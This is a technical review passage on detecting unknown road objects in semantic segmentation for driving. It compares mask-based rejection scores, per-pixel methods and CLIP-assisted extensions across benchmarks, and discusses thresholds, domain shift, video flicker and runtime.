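Component measures make misses easier to see. On the obstacle track, maximised entropy had an FPR95 of only 0.8, but at the benchmark's chosen threshold it missed 136 of the 388 true components even under the loosest test, which requires an overlap of more than 0.25. It missed 247 when the test required an overlap of more than 0.75.

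FPR95 is calculated over pixels and at a different threshold from the component results, so a low FPR95 does not mean that a detector finds 95% of objects when it is used.

Component F1 does not show why a method missed an object. Reporting misses separately for lookalikes, distant objects and objects inside the road mask would show more clearly what remains to be fixed.

### Unknown category or hazard

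A rejection score indicates whether an object belongs to a known class, not whether it is a hazard. Nayal and colleagues accept that "car" can be a semantically correct label for the toy car, but still count the case as a failure because the toy would be dangerous on a real road.

The benchmarks use different criteria to label objects. The anomaly track labels an object by the Cityscapes class definitions, wherever the object is. Chan and colleagues admit that some class boundaries are unclear, such as those between cars, vans and rickshaws, and they introduced the obstacle track partly for this reason. That track counts anything enclosed by the drivable area as an obstacle, whatever its class, but excludes unusual patches of road surface.

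The original Lost and Found dataset also labels hazards, and Fishyscapes turns it into a test of unknown categories by leaving out the children and bicycles. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) scores the Fishyscapes test images only within the drivable area, which combines a category rule for the objects with a hazard rule for their location.

Applied to three examples, the rules give these labels:

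| Test set | Toy car on the road | Child on the road | Cow in a field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly track | Normal if it counts as a car | Normal | Unknown |
| Obstacle track | Obstacle | Obstacle under the rule, but not included | Void |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | Unclear | Removed if labelled as a hazard | Void if part of the background |
| Fishyscapes Static | Not among the pasted objects | Normal | Unknown if pasted in |

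It is unclear whether Fishyscapes Lost and Found includes toy cars, because descriptions of the set differ. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* describes it as keeping only images whose foreground anomalies fit no Cityscapes class, which could exclude toy cars. Blum and colleagues mention removing only children and bicycles.

The obstacle track does not fully test for hazards either, because Chan and colleagues chose objects that also count as unknown. A method can therefore do well on it without flagging any known class as a hazard.

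The consequences of a miss for the vehicle depend on which class claims the object. If the network labels a toy car as a car, the driving system still has an object to avoid, though it may misjudge the distance. If the road mask covers a box, the segmentation map shows clear road. AP and FPR95 count these two errors equally when the objects have the same size and score.

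## False alarms in new places and the choice of a threshold

A rejection score can also make the opposite error and mark a known class as unknown because the network recognises it only weakly. Suppose a road mask covers a snowy road with a value of 0.6, and its query gives road a probability of 0.5 and no-object the rest. The class score for road is then 0.30. A box on a clear road gets the same score if a road mask with a class probability of 0.94 covers it with a value of 0.32. If no other mask covers the snow or the box, RbA scores both at −0.29, EAM at −0.30 and Mask2Anomaly at 0.70, so no threshold can flag the box without also flagging the snow. Summing the class scores, which stops RbA from flagging border pixels, does not help here because the total itself is low.

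The early results suggested that mask methods cope well with unfamiliar scenes. RbA's lead was largest on Road Anomaly, whose images look least like Cityscapes, and Zeng and Tomite say that mask networks significantly reduce false detections. Ackermann and Sakaridis are more cautious and say that rejection may fail under large changes of scene. Two later studies tested this.

### Fog, snow and night

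In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish new classes of object from known classes with a new appearance. They show that a detector trained with outlier exposure can confuse the two, giving high anomaly scores to cars in unusual colours or people in unusual clothes.

Gao and colleagues trained on Cityscapes and tested on two sets that contain both kinds of change. ACDC-POC has 200 street photographs in fog, rain, snow or darkness, with unknown objects added by an image generator. MUAD has 240 computer-generated scenes. Of the four methods, they ran only Mask2Anomaly on these sets. They included RbA and EAM only in their comparison on Road Anomaly and the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, and did not include Maskomaly.

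The first three rows below are per-pixel networks. RPL uses outlier exposure, and MultiShiftSeg is Gao and colleagues' own method, here on Mask2Former.

| Method | ACDC-POC AP / FPR95 | ACDC-POC mIoU | MUAD AP / FPR95 | MUAD mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.92 / 55.50 | 46.89 | 1.34 / 72.78 | 29.47 |
| Training with altered colours, blur and similar changes | 2.09 / 72.79 | 48.60 | 0.99 / 81.08 | 29.42 |
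| RPL | 77.84 / 1.20 | 46.35 | 27.70 / 24.45 | 29.86 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 73.77 / 3.60 | 47.32 | 39.32 / 41.24 | 23.43 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 90.42 / 0.46 | 51.75 | 45.65 / 24.70 | 28.44 |

RPL had a lower FPR95 than Mask2Anomaly on both sets, so masks did not clearly reduce false alarms. However, the two networks have different backbones, and Mask2Anomaly had the higher AP on MUAD. Its mIoU on known classes varied with the conditions, from 67.3 in fog to 45.2 in snow and 29.5 at night.

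Training on altered images is only a partial solution. In the second row, it raised mIoU on ACDC-POC but made the detection of unknown objects worse. A network that learns to accept unfamiliar appearances may also become less likely to flag unfamiliar objects.

MultiShiftSeg therefore trains on both changes at once. Gao and colleagues paste the outline of an unknown object into a Cityscapes label map, then have an image generator draw the whole scene in a different place, weather or time of day. Let u_o be the anomaly score of an unknown pixel, u_i that of a known pixel in an original image, and u_c that of a known pixel in a generated image. The loss adds three terms over pairs of pixels:

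max(0, λ₁ − (u_o − u_i)) + max(0, λ₂ − (u_o − u_c)) + max(0, λ₃ + (u_c − u_i)).

The first two terms push the scores of unknown pixels above those of known ones, by margins of 0.7 and 0.5 on Mask2Former. The third is meant to keep a known pixel's score similar in both versions of the scene. As printed, with λ₃ = 0.2, it reaches zero only when the pixel scores at least 0.2 lower in the generated version than in the original, which is a stronger requirement than similarity.

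When Gao and colleagues replaced Mask2Anomaly's pasted COCO objects with the new images alone, AP on Road Anomaly improved from 79.70 to 85.47, but FPR95 worsened from 13.45 to 22.38. Their full training procedure improved AP to 90.17 and FPR95 to 7.54. The gains on ACDC-POC may be slightly overstated, because an image generator also produced the test objects.

### From Cityscapes to Indian roads

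The second study uses real objects in real traffic. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojir and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, a set of images from Indian roads. It has 3,436 training images without unknown objects and 980 test images with them. A further 1,140 labelled frames come from short clips recorded with a consumer dashboard camera. The unknown objects lie on the road or within two metres of it and include animals, tyres, water tanks and piles of sand. The evaluation excludes common local objects that Cityscapes lacks, such as auto-rickshaws.

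Unlike the five older test sets, ISSU lets researchers compare networks trained on similar roads with networks trained on Cityscapes, using the same test images. Laskar and colleagues ran RbA, EAM and Mask2Anomaly, all with outlier exposure, but not Maskomaly. PixOOD and JSRNet are per-pixel methods. The table gives AP / FPR95 for the 980 images, first over the whole scene and then counting only road and unknown pixels.

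| Method | Whole scene, trained on ISSU | Whole scene, trained on Cityscapes | Road only, trained on ISSU | Road only, trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 79.1 / 3.9 | 56.4 / 80.7 | 95.8 / 1.7 | 76.1 / 68.9 |
| EAM | 76.8 / 4.2 | 54.5 / 95.4 | 95.6 / 1.6 | 61.4 / 93.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 32.0 / 66.9 | 37.5 / 79.8 | 48.9 / 78.5 | 63.3 / 45.8 |
| PixOOD | 20.3 / 39.4 | 11.4 / 73.7 | 93.1 / 4.3 | 92.3 / 5.1 |
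| JSRNet | 4.2 / 56.1 | 3.6 / 55.7 | 85.7 / 8.4 | 80.7 / 11.9 |

With training images from similar roads, RbA and EAM did far better than the per-pixel methods over the whole scene. With Cityscapes training, they kept their lead in AP, but their FPR95 rose from about 4 to over 80. On the road alone, PixOOD and JSRNet hardly changed and overtook RbA and EAM. PixOOD's DINOv2 features may explain its stability, but JSRNet was also stable and builds on an older per-pixel network. Mask2Anomaly was an exception, with a higher AP after Cityscapes training than after ISSU training. This result is hard to interpret because its ISSU training may have gone badly, giving an mIoU of only 53.9, against about 73 for RbA and EAM.

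The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* attributes high FPR95 values to unknown objects that the network misses completely or in part, so a high value does not necessarily mean that the network has begun to score familiar things as unknown. Precision and coverage of whole components show more clearly which error grew. When training moved from ISSU to Cityscapes, RbA's average component precision fell from 25.7 to 15.5, while its average overlap with true objects fell only from 36.9 to 33.2, which points to more false alarms. For EAM, precision rose slightly from 23.0 to 25.2 and overlap fell from 39.1 to 30.4, which points to more misses. The evaluation can use a different threshold in each case, so part of these differences may only reflect trading one error for the other.

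The results are less dramatic when the false-positive rate is fixed at 5% instead: RbA caught 95.9% of the unknown pixels with ISSU training and 79.0% with Cityscapes training. But more than 70% of the area flagged by the Cityscapes-trained network is still a false alarm, because known classes cover 89.6% of the test pixels and unknown objects only 2.18%. The network correctly flags about 1.7% of all pixels and wrongly flags about 4.5%.

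Laskar and colleagues also measured segmentation with the detector's mistakes included. At the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels, including these mistakes lowered RbA's mIoU from 72.9 to 67.8 when it was trained on ISSU, but from 57.5 to 11.9 when it was trained on Cityscapes.

Even networks trained on ISSU did worse in poor light and with a different camera. In night, rain, fog or dawn images, RbA's FPR95 was 74.4, compared with 3.4 in good daylight, although AP fell only from 79.6 to 75.4. There are only 132 such images, so a few missed objects could account for much of the jump. For EAM, FPR95 rose from 3.6 to 14.7. The low-light figures for EAM and UNO are identical to the last digit, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. On the dashboard-camera clips, RbA's AP dropped to 37.7 and EAM's to 38.7. These clips also show different scenes, and unknown objects cover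 a smaller share of the pixels, so the camera is not the only possible cause.

### Averaging the features of similar pixels

Zeng and Tomite trace such errors to the pixel features, which a network compares with a learned vector for each region or class. Unusual lighting or road material can move the features of a known pixel away from the vector for its class, and those of an unknown pixel towards the vector for a known class. In one of their examples, a boar stands on a gravel road and PEBAL marks much of the gravel as unknown, because Cityscapes has no such road. But the features of pixels on the same surface tend to stay close to one another.

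Their correction, the averaging step that raised RbA's component F1, is called Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds and uses this remaining similarity. It first computes the cosine similarity W_ij between the features of every two pixels i and j, then turns the similarities into weights that sum to one for each pixel:

S_ij = exp(W_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(W_ik / τ), with S_ii = 0 and the sum running over k ≠ i.

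With τ = 0.01, a pixel whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so only very similar pixels matter. The features m are then updated repeatedly from their starting values m⁰:

m^(t+1) = α · S · m^t + (1 − α) · m⁰, with α = 0.99.

Each step replaces 99% of a pixel's features with a weighted average of those of its closest matches. If most of the gravel still has road-like features, this averaging pulls the stray patches back towards road. To save memory with mask networks, Zeng and Tomite run only 5 or 20 steps and divide the feature map into quarters, so a patch can draw features only from its own quarter of the image.

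These are the results of adding the step to RbA with outlier exposure, as AP / FPR95:

| Test set | RbA | RbA with random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Road Anomaly | 85.42 / 6.92 | 87.34 / 5.27 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 70.81 / 6.30 | 71.16 / 6.12 |
| Anomaly track | 90.86 / 11.59 | 92.00 / 10.15 |
| Obstacle track | 91.85 / 0.46 | 93.30 / 0.28 |

The gain was smallest on Lost and Found, which fits the diagnosis because that dataset was recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes. Mask2Anomaly's AP on Road Anomaly stayed at about 80, but its FPR95 fell from 13.95 to 7.45.

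Zeng and Tomite acknowledge that the step helps little when the trained network is badly wrong. If the network is wrong about most of the gravel, averaging would spread that error to the few patches it had recognised.

### Flicker in video

A driving system receives a stream of images, and an object that appears and disappears from the anomaly map is hard to act on. Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, therefore tested methods on four sets of road videos. Their consistency measure looks at a window of several frames and takes the pixels that lie on an obstacle in every frame. VC is the share of these that the method also flags in every frame. A method that flags everything would get a perfect VC, so they compute the same measure for the background and combine the two:

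VC* = 2 · VC_obstacle · VC_background / (VC_obstacle + VC_background).

The table gives AP / VC*, in percent, for the three datasets on which the paper reports RbA. The first two were recorded in Germany, and the third, LidarSOD, in India. CC-SAM2, the paper's own method, builds on the video segmentation model SAM 2 and uses neighbouring frames. All the other methods score each frame separately.

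| Method | Lost and Found | SOS | LidarSOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 43.01 / 36.54 | 86.19 / 44.70 | 2.05 / 23.99 |
| EAM | 7.33 / 49.33 | 71.76 / 43.75 | 5.10 / 37.81 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 14.99 / 48.86 | 64.81 / 52.42 | 2.55 / 26.36 |
| Maximum logit | 10.39 / 52.11 | 74.44 / 60.21 | 1.80 / 37.53 |
| CC-SAM2 | 57.83 / 54.15 | 79.24 / 43.27 | 14.00 / 40.48 |

The ranking of the three mask methods changes with the set and the measure. RbA has the highest AP of the three on both German sets, but EAM and Mask2Anomaly are more consistent than RbA on Lost and Found. EAM is the best of the three on LidarSOD by both measures. On a fourth set, with much longer videos from China, VC* was 1.62 for EAM and 0.02 for Mask2Anomaly, compared with 8.28 for CC-SAM2.

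Rai and colleagues conclude that ignoring time leads to inconsistent maps. The evidence is weaker on the shorter videos, because maximum logit is more consistent than CC-SAM2 on SOS even though it scores each frame separately. VC* also does not separate flicker from ordinary misses. Over a ten-frame window, an object flagged in nine frames gets a VC of zero, the same as an object that is never flagged.

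The threshold also affects VC*, which is computed from a yes-or-no map. The energy score has an AP of 65.85 on SOS but a VC* of exactly 0 on all three sets. A threshold that flags every pixel or none would produce this result, so part of the VC* ranking may reflect how well the threshold suited each score.

In example images from LidarSOD, Rai and colleagues saw many false alarms from all the methods, and even more at night. They attribute this to the difference between Indian roads and the German roads in the training images.

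### What AP and FPR95 leave out

A vehicle needs a threshold before it sets off, but AP and FPR95 depend only on the ranking of pixels within a test set.

Suppose that known pixels in one city score between 0.05 and 0.2 and unknown pixels between 0.6 and 0.9 (these numbers are invented). In a second city with darker roads, known pixels score between 0.3 and 0.5 and unknown pixels between 0.7 and 0.95. The network has an AP of 100 and an FPR95 of 0 in both cities. But a threshold of 0.25, which separates known from unknown pixels perfectly in the first city, flags every pixel in the second.

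Ackermann and Sakaridis propose a measure of how much room there is for choosing a threshold. The Maximal Detection Margin (MDM) is the length of the longest unbroken range of thresholds that all give a good enough result:

MDM is the width of the widest range of thresholds, between 0 and 1, over which F1 stays above a chosen limit.

F1 here balances precision and recall. These are the results on Road Anomaly, in percent:

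| Method | AP | MDM at an F1 of 60 | MDM at an F1 of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly, default | 70.9 | 67.1 | 35.9 |
| Maskomaly, number of masks chosen for AP | 80.8 | 62.6 | 20.8 |
| Maximised entropy | 79.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 |
| ObsNet | 54.7 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

Maskomaly achieves an F1 above 60 at thresholds across 67% of the scale, compared with 25% for maximised entropy, although maximised entropy has an AP almost nine points higher. If the disputed lower AP of 48.85 for maximised entropy is correct, Maskomaly leads on both measures. Comparing the two versions of Maskomaly avoids that uncertainty and shows the same trade-off, since choosing the number of masks for the highest AP narrowed the range of usable thresholds, especially at an F1 of 70.

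Maskomaly's wide margin probably comes from mask values that are mostly close to 0 or 1, which leave few pixels with intermediate scores. But MDM also depends on how a method scales its scores. If the usable thresholds run from 0.01 to 0.26, the margin is 25. Taking the square root of every score changes neither AP nor FPR95, but it moves the range to 0.10–0.51 and raises the margin to 41. RbA and EAM produce scores of 0 or below, so they would need rescaling first, and their MDM would depend on the rescaling used.

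### A threshold carried to another city

A method with a wide margin on one dataset may still need a different threshold on another. For example, its usable range could be 0.2–0.5 in one city and 0.6–0.9 in another. The margin would be 30 in each city, but no single threshold would work in both.

The ISSU results do not show how often this happens, because Laskar and colleagues set the thresholds for 95% detection and 5% false alarms separately on each test set and do not report how a threshold fixed on Cityscapes would perform in India. Their results show that the ranking of pixels gets worse, which a better threshold cannot fix, but not how far the scores shift overall.

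ISSU's labels would allow a direct test. One could choose the threshold that flags 1% of known pixels in the Cityscapes validation images, which requires no unknown objects, and apply it unchanged to ISSU. Measuring the share of each known class that it flags, in daylight and in poor light, would show which known classes cause the false alarms. One could also measure the share of unknown objects it misses.

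*DriveOSS* (2026), a newer dataset, could extend this test to other sensors because it combines six cameras with LiDAR. It also covers five environmental conditions. Its 19 drives with only known classes follow different routes from its 33 drives with unknown objects, so a threshold chosen on the first group would be tested in new places on the second.

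## Whether rejection needs knowledge from outside the known classes

A rejection score can miss unknown objects that resemble known classes and raise false alarms on unfamiliar roads because it uses only what the network learned in training. Researchers disagree on whether to make better use of the network's outputs or have a model with broader training check them.

Ackermann and Sakaridis hold that the trained network is enough. Some of its masks already fall on unknown objects, so finding them takes little extra computation and no list of what might appear. RbA's good results after training only on Cityscapes also support this.

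*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* argues that such a score depends on what the network learned about its own classes. It calls the segmentation network an "insider" and proposes adding a model trained on images and text as an outside "observer". *VL4AD* (2024) makes a similar case, noting that standard training sets contain few visual concepts. The argument is strongest for unknown objects that look like a known class, such as tractors, which another model's features might separate from trucks.

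The two positions differ less than they seem to, because both usually draw on data from outside the known classes. Mask2Former's backbone is usually pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with many animals and machines, and RbA gets its best results when trained on images with pasted COCO objects. It remains unclear whether adding another model at test time helps enough to justify the extra computation.

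### Adding text to the class scores

Two systems add CLIP to the ResNet-50 version of Mask2Anomaly. CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

MMRAS+, the system in *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road*, uses CLIP to turn 85 prompts with Cityscapes class names into text vectors. Comparing these with the image features gives a second score f_k(x) for each class, which it mixes with Mask2Anomaly's own:

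l_k(x) = α · L_k(x) + (1 − α) · f_k(x).

The anomaly score is 1 − max_k l_k(x). A tree that the network recognises only weakly may still match the text for vegetation, which lowers its anomaly score. The last step averages this score with the original one.

All the methods in the MMRAS+ comparison use the same trained weights, and so the same backbone and training data. AP on Road Anomaly rose from 79.53 to 82.65, while FPR95 hardly changed. On the validation images of both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, however, MMRAS+ and maximum logit have identical figures throughout, so the text apparently had no effect there. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, MMRAS+ had an AP of 1.21, against 1.00 for the Mask2Anomaly baseline. Rai and colleagues reported 69.41 for Mask2Anomaly on the same validation images, so something in this setup went wrong and the comparison is of little use.

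VL-Anomaly, from *Vision-Language Feature Alignment*, trains extra layers that align the network's pixel features and queries with CLIP's text vectors for the 19 classes. Its anomaly score combines three measures of how well a pixel fits each known class:

score(x) = 1 − max_k [0.7 · S_conf,k(x) + 0.2 · S_text,k(x) + 0.1 · S_img,k].

S_conf is the network's usual confidence, and S_text compares the aligned pixel features with the class text. S_img compares the whole image with the class text, so it has the same value at every pixel. It can show that a street contains cars, but not where an unknown object is. The other two measures use features from the segmentation network, so CLIP's image encoder never processes the object separately.

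VL-Anomaly shows almost no gain in AP over Mask2Anomaly's published result on the Lost and Found validation images. The VL-Anomaly paper reports that AP rises from 46.0 to 69.5 and FPR95 worsens from 4.4 to 8.4, but its baseline figures match Mask2Anomaly's published test results, while its new figures are for the validation images, where the published AP is 69.41. VL-Anomaly may still reduce false alarms, because its baseline was trained without Mask2Anomaly's refinement mask, and Rai and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 24.07 without that mask.

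The figures for the anomaly track have the same problem. VL-Anomaly's AP of 95.1 is 6.4 points above Mask2Anomaly's published test result, but only 2 points above the 93.11 that the MMRAS+ paper measured on the validation images. Road Anomaly has no such split, and VL-Anomaly's AP there was half a point lower than the baseline's.

### One image through the Maskomaly extension

In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Zhiran Yan and Gordon Elger leave Mask2Former unchanged and use CLIP to check individual objects. Suppose a street contains a crate, a dog that the network labels as a person, a wet patch of road, and a flat grey box that looks like asphalt.

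1. **Rejection and acceptance.** The road mask has a value of 0.4 on both the crate and the wet patch, and its query gives road a probability of 0.95. Rejection is therefore 1 − 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62. None of Maskomaly's selected masks covers either region, so acceptance is 0 and the combined score is 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.37. The dog and the grey box score only 0.09, because a person mask covers the dog and the road mask covers the box.
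2. **Gaps in the road.** In this trained network, query 20 outlines the road. The method keeps the pixels where its mask exceeds 0.5, fills in the outline to get a polygon, and looks for parts of the polygon that the mask does not cover. The crate, the dog and the wet patch are all gaps. The grey box is not, because the road mask covers it.
3. **The CLIP check.** The method crops each gap from the photograph and compares it with 19 prompts, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one class gets a probability above 0.8, the gap counts as known. Otherwise its pixels get an anomaly score of 0.99.

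| Region | Score before the check | Gap in the road? | Top CLIP probability | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | 0.37 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Dog labelled as a person | 0.09 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Wet patch of road | 0.37 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Grey box inside the road mask | 0.09 | No | Not checked | 0.09 |

The extension can recover an object, such as the dog, that the network has assigned to a known class. The dog is confidently labelled a person, but it is still checked because the search for gaps uses only the road mask. The grey box remains undetected because it is never passed to CLIP.

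The wet patch's final score is uncertain because the paper's text and formula differ. The text sets the score of gaps that pass as known to 0.05, while the formula leaves it unchanged, as in the table. With the formula, the added steps can only raise scores, so the CLIP check prevents new false alarms from the gap search but removes none of Maskomaly's own. With the version in the text, the check could remove Maskomaly's false alarms, but it could also erase an unknown object that Maskomaly had already found.

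CLIP can make both kinds of mistake. If it fails to recognise the wet patch as road, the score rises from 0.37 to 0.99. It can also wrongly assign the crate to a known class, because the 19 probabilities must sum to one even if no prompt fits. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) notes that CLIP-like models normally choose among a fixed set of classes, and *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (2023) describes the original CLIP as lacking "no" logic.

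A small difference in similarity can cause the error. CLIP usually multiplies its similarities by 100 before the softmax. If the crate has a similarity of 0.25 to "traffic sign" and 0.20 to each of the other 18 prompts, "traffic sign" gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 18 · e^−5) = 0.89, and the crate is accepted as a known object.

Yan and Elger therefore offer optional prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road". If this prompt also has a similarity of 0.25, the probability of "traffic sign" drops to 0.47 and the method flags the crate. Extra prompts can only lower the probabilities of the 19 classes, so they can only add detections. On Lost and Found, the prompts raised AP from 67.41 to 75.01, which suggests that the check had been clearing real unknown objects.

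The gap search suits small obstacles because it finds only objects surrounded by road. On a flat road, the top of anything taller than the camera appears above the horizon, where road cannot surround it. Consistent with this limit, AP on validation images rose from 17.20 to 67.41 on Lost and Found and from 88.47 to 93.15 on the obstacle track, but fell from 94.13 to 92.83 on the anomaly track, where objects are larger.

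The 50-point gain on Lost and Found also reflects a weak baseline, since RbA without outlier exposure had already reached 60.96. On Fishyscapes Static, the extension's AP of 65.35 is below the 69.5 that Ackermann and Sakaridis reported for the original Maskomaly. Yan and Elger do not test the gap search without CLIP, so their results do not show how much of any gain needed an outside model.

### An object detector and the layout of the road

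*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around objects described in text. Grounding DINO also receives the predicted segmentation and two maps of the segmentation network's uncertainty. A small network then sets one anomaly threshold inside the boxes and another outside. A lower threshold inside a box can recover an object with a weak anomaly score, if the detector finds it.

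Grounding DINO improved results only when it was given information from the narrower model. Liu and colleagues tested it with the per-pixel method RPL. Without the uncertainty maps, treating everything outside the detector's boxes as normal lowered AP on Road Anomaly from 71.60 to 63.33 and raised FPR95 from 17.74 to 28.50. They attribute this to the detector's limited ability to find unknown objects. Feeding it the uncertainty maps raised AP to 85.11, and adding the separate thresholds raised it to 87.13.

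LARAD has no separate checking model. Its outside knowledge comes from its DINOv2 backbone and its training images. Mu and colleagues argue that other methods rely on unusual texture and so miss familiar things in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone or a bin in the driving lane. They therefore train on Cityscapes objects moved onto the road. An added layer shares information between neighbouring image patches so that the network can consider the layout around an object.

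The moved objects raised AP on Road Anomaly from 92.08 to 94.13. Replacing the anomaly map that directs LARAD's queries with a uniform one lowered AP only to 93.32, so LARAD depends little on its rejection score. In one published failure, it marks distant mountains as unknown. Mu and colleagues also say that its use of layout makes it less sensitive to the very small, isolated obstacles in Lost and Found.

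All five systems have results on Road Anomaly:

| System | Added model | Baseline | Baseline AP / FPR95 | New AP / FPR95 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRAS+ | CLIP text encoder | Mask2Anomaly | 79.53 / 13.55 | 82.65 / 13.35 | Not reported |
| VL-Anomaly | CLIP | Mask2Anomaly | 79.7 / 13.2 | 79.2 / 12.9 | 8.3 to 6.7 |
| Road polygon and CLIP | CLIP | Maskomaly, rerun | 73.19 / 28.87 | 75.28 / 28.89 | Not reported |
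| OoDDINO | Grounding DINO | Mask2Anomaly | 79.70 / 13.45 | 85.66 / 7.33 | Not reported |
| OoDDINO | Grounding DINO | RbA | 85.42 / 6.92 | 95.21 / 2.11 | 4.56 to 3.51, measured on RPL |
| LARAD | None, but a DINOv2 backbone | None with the same backbone | Not applicable | 94.13 / 3.96 | 13.76 |

The three CLIP systems changed AP by between −0.5 and +3.1 points. OoDDINO's gains are much larger, but Liu and colleagues also train its added parts on synthetic anomaly images, and they do not report a version with the same extra training and no detector. LARAD changes both the backbone and the training data. With only pasted COCO objects, its AP was 89.38, compared with 85.42 for tuned RbA, so much of its lead may come from its DINOv2 backbone.

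### Fewer false alarms or recovered objects?

Component results help to separate these two kinds of gain, since recovered objects should raise overlap and fewer false alarms should raise precision.

| System and track | Overlap, before and after | Precision, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VL-Anomaly on Mask2Anomaly, anomaly track | 60.4 to 59.6 | 45.7 to 50.1 |
| VL-Anomaly on Mask2Anomaly, obstacle track | 61.4 to 61.2 | 70.3 to 73.4 |
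| OoDDINO on RbA, anomaly track | 55.7 to 46.2 | 52.1 to 55.2 |
| OoDDINO on RbA, obstacle track | 58.4 to 73.0 | 58.8 to 80.4 |

VL-Anomaly's predictions became more precise without covering more of the unknown objects, which suggests fewer false alarms. This fits its stated aim of suppressing false responses to sky and vegetation. But the comparison is reliable only if both sets of figures come from the same images, which is doubtful given the mixed baselines.

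OoDDINO reduced coverage on the anomaly track, where RbA's AP fell from 90.9 to 85.6, although FPR95 improved from 11.6 to 7.7. On the obstacle track, the large rise in overlap suggests that OoDDINO found small objects, or parts of them, that RbA had missed.

The road-polygon extension is the clearest case of recovery on Lost and Found. If its formula is correct, no score can go down, so the fall in FPR95 from 35.72 to 11.20 must come from unknown objects whose scores went up. But none of these papers reports how many of the recovered objects had a confident known label, or gives separate results for lookalikes. The argument for outside knowledge is strongest for confidently labelled objects and lookalikes, but it is almost untested on them.

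### Objects that are unknown only to Cityscapes

CLIP's training pairs came from the internet, and so did the photographs in Road Anomaly and the anomaly track. The pairs almost certainly include cows, tractors and tyres, and could include some of the test photographs.

Work on CLIP deals with this by redefining the task. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection* defines an unknown object as one outside the task's classes, regardless of what was in the pretraining data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) likewise counts a sample as unknown if it matches none of the class names the user supplies. A cow on the road is then unknown to a system with the Cityscapes classes, even if CLIP was trained on thousands of pictures of cows.

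*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) sorts methods by whether they use outlier images and whether they are given outlier texts. Yan and Elger's optional prompts are a borderline case because they describe unknown objects in general without naming any.

It is unclear how much prior exposure helps. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) used 15 million of CLIP's pretraining images as stand-ins for unknown objects. It found no clear correlation between a dataset's distance from those images and how well CLIP detected unknown samples. This result is weak evidence against a simple effect of familiarity, because the study compared whole datasets and covered only a small part of the pretraining data.

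The source of a system's knowledge about cows doesn't matter when a vehicle has to avoid one. Prior exposure matters for safety if engineers use the benchmark to predict how a system will handle objects with few photographs online, such as a broken machine part or a load wrapped in torn sheeting. CLIP may have no advantage on these objects, and engineers could not tell that from a high score on cows. In that case, the benchmark measures how well a system separates the 19 known classes from other common things, which is a useful but narrower skill. Pretrained backbones and pasted COCO objects raise the same concern to a lesser degree.

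### The cost, and a search limited to the road

Mu and colleagues object that chains of large models are too slow for a vehicle. Their example is a system that adds SAM, a large general segmentation model, to RbA. Adding SAM doubled the time per image from 0.183 to 0.367 seconds on the same type of graphics card. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.5 metres in 0.183 seconds and 5.1 metres in 0.367 seconds. LARAD takes 0.073 seconds, in which the car travels 1 metre, but it was timed on a different card.

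Adding OoDDINO to RPL raises the number of parameters from 168 million to 660 million and the distance travelled per image from 3.0 to 4.0 metres. Liu and colleagues suggest running it only on selected frames, which saves computation but delays the detection of anything that appears between them. Speed is also a problem without outside models, since RbA by itself processes fewer than six images per second.

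Limiting the search to the road also reduces false alarms, with less computation and no outside model. Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025), who built the system with SAM, argue in *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* that anomalies in roadside vegetation or distant buildings are irrelevant to driving. They multiply RbA's map by a road mask, an idea related to Mask2Anomaly's refinement mask.

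An object on the road leaves a hole in the road mask, so the method has to fill the hole before multiplying. Zheng and colleagues say they fill small holes by shrinking the mask and then enlarging it, but this removes small specks instead. Filling holes requires enlarging the mask first. If the steps are run as printed, the multiplication would set the score of a crate on the road to zero, although a later stage also uses the original map and could restore the score.

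Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an object can extend beyond the drivable area, which is the reason for that later stage. A strict limit would also exclude a deer on the verge until it stepped onto the road. The limit depends on the network's own road mask, so it is likely to fail in snow or on gravel, where rejection is already difficult.

### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test would keep one Mask2Former network frozen and use one set of training images, one graphics card and the same candidate regions throughout. It would compare four versions:

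- RbA's score alone
- RbA's score, with every gap in the road flagged as unknown
- the same gaps, checked by a small classifier trained only on crops from Cityscapes
- the same gaps, checked by CLIP

If the second version matched the fourth, knowledge of where the road lies would be enough. If the third matched the fourth, the benefit would come from examining each object a second time, and CLIP's broader training would add nothing. The results would show that rejection needs outside knowledge only if the CLIP version clearly outperformed both the second and the third.

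The test photographs should be new, so that no model can have trained on them. Half of the objects should be common online and the other half built for the test, with lookalikes of known classes in both halves. If CLIP led only on the common objects, that would mean it had extended the list of familiar objects without solving the problem of unfamiliar ones.
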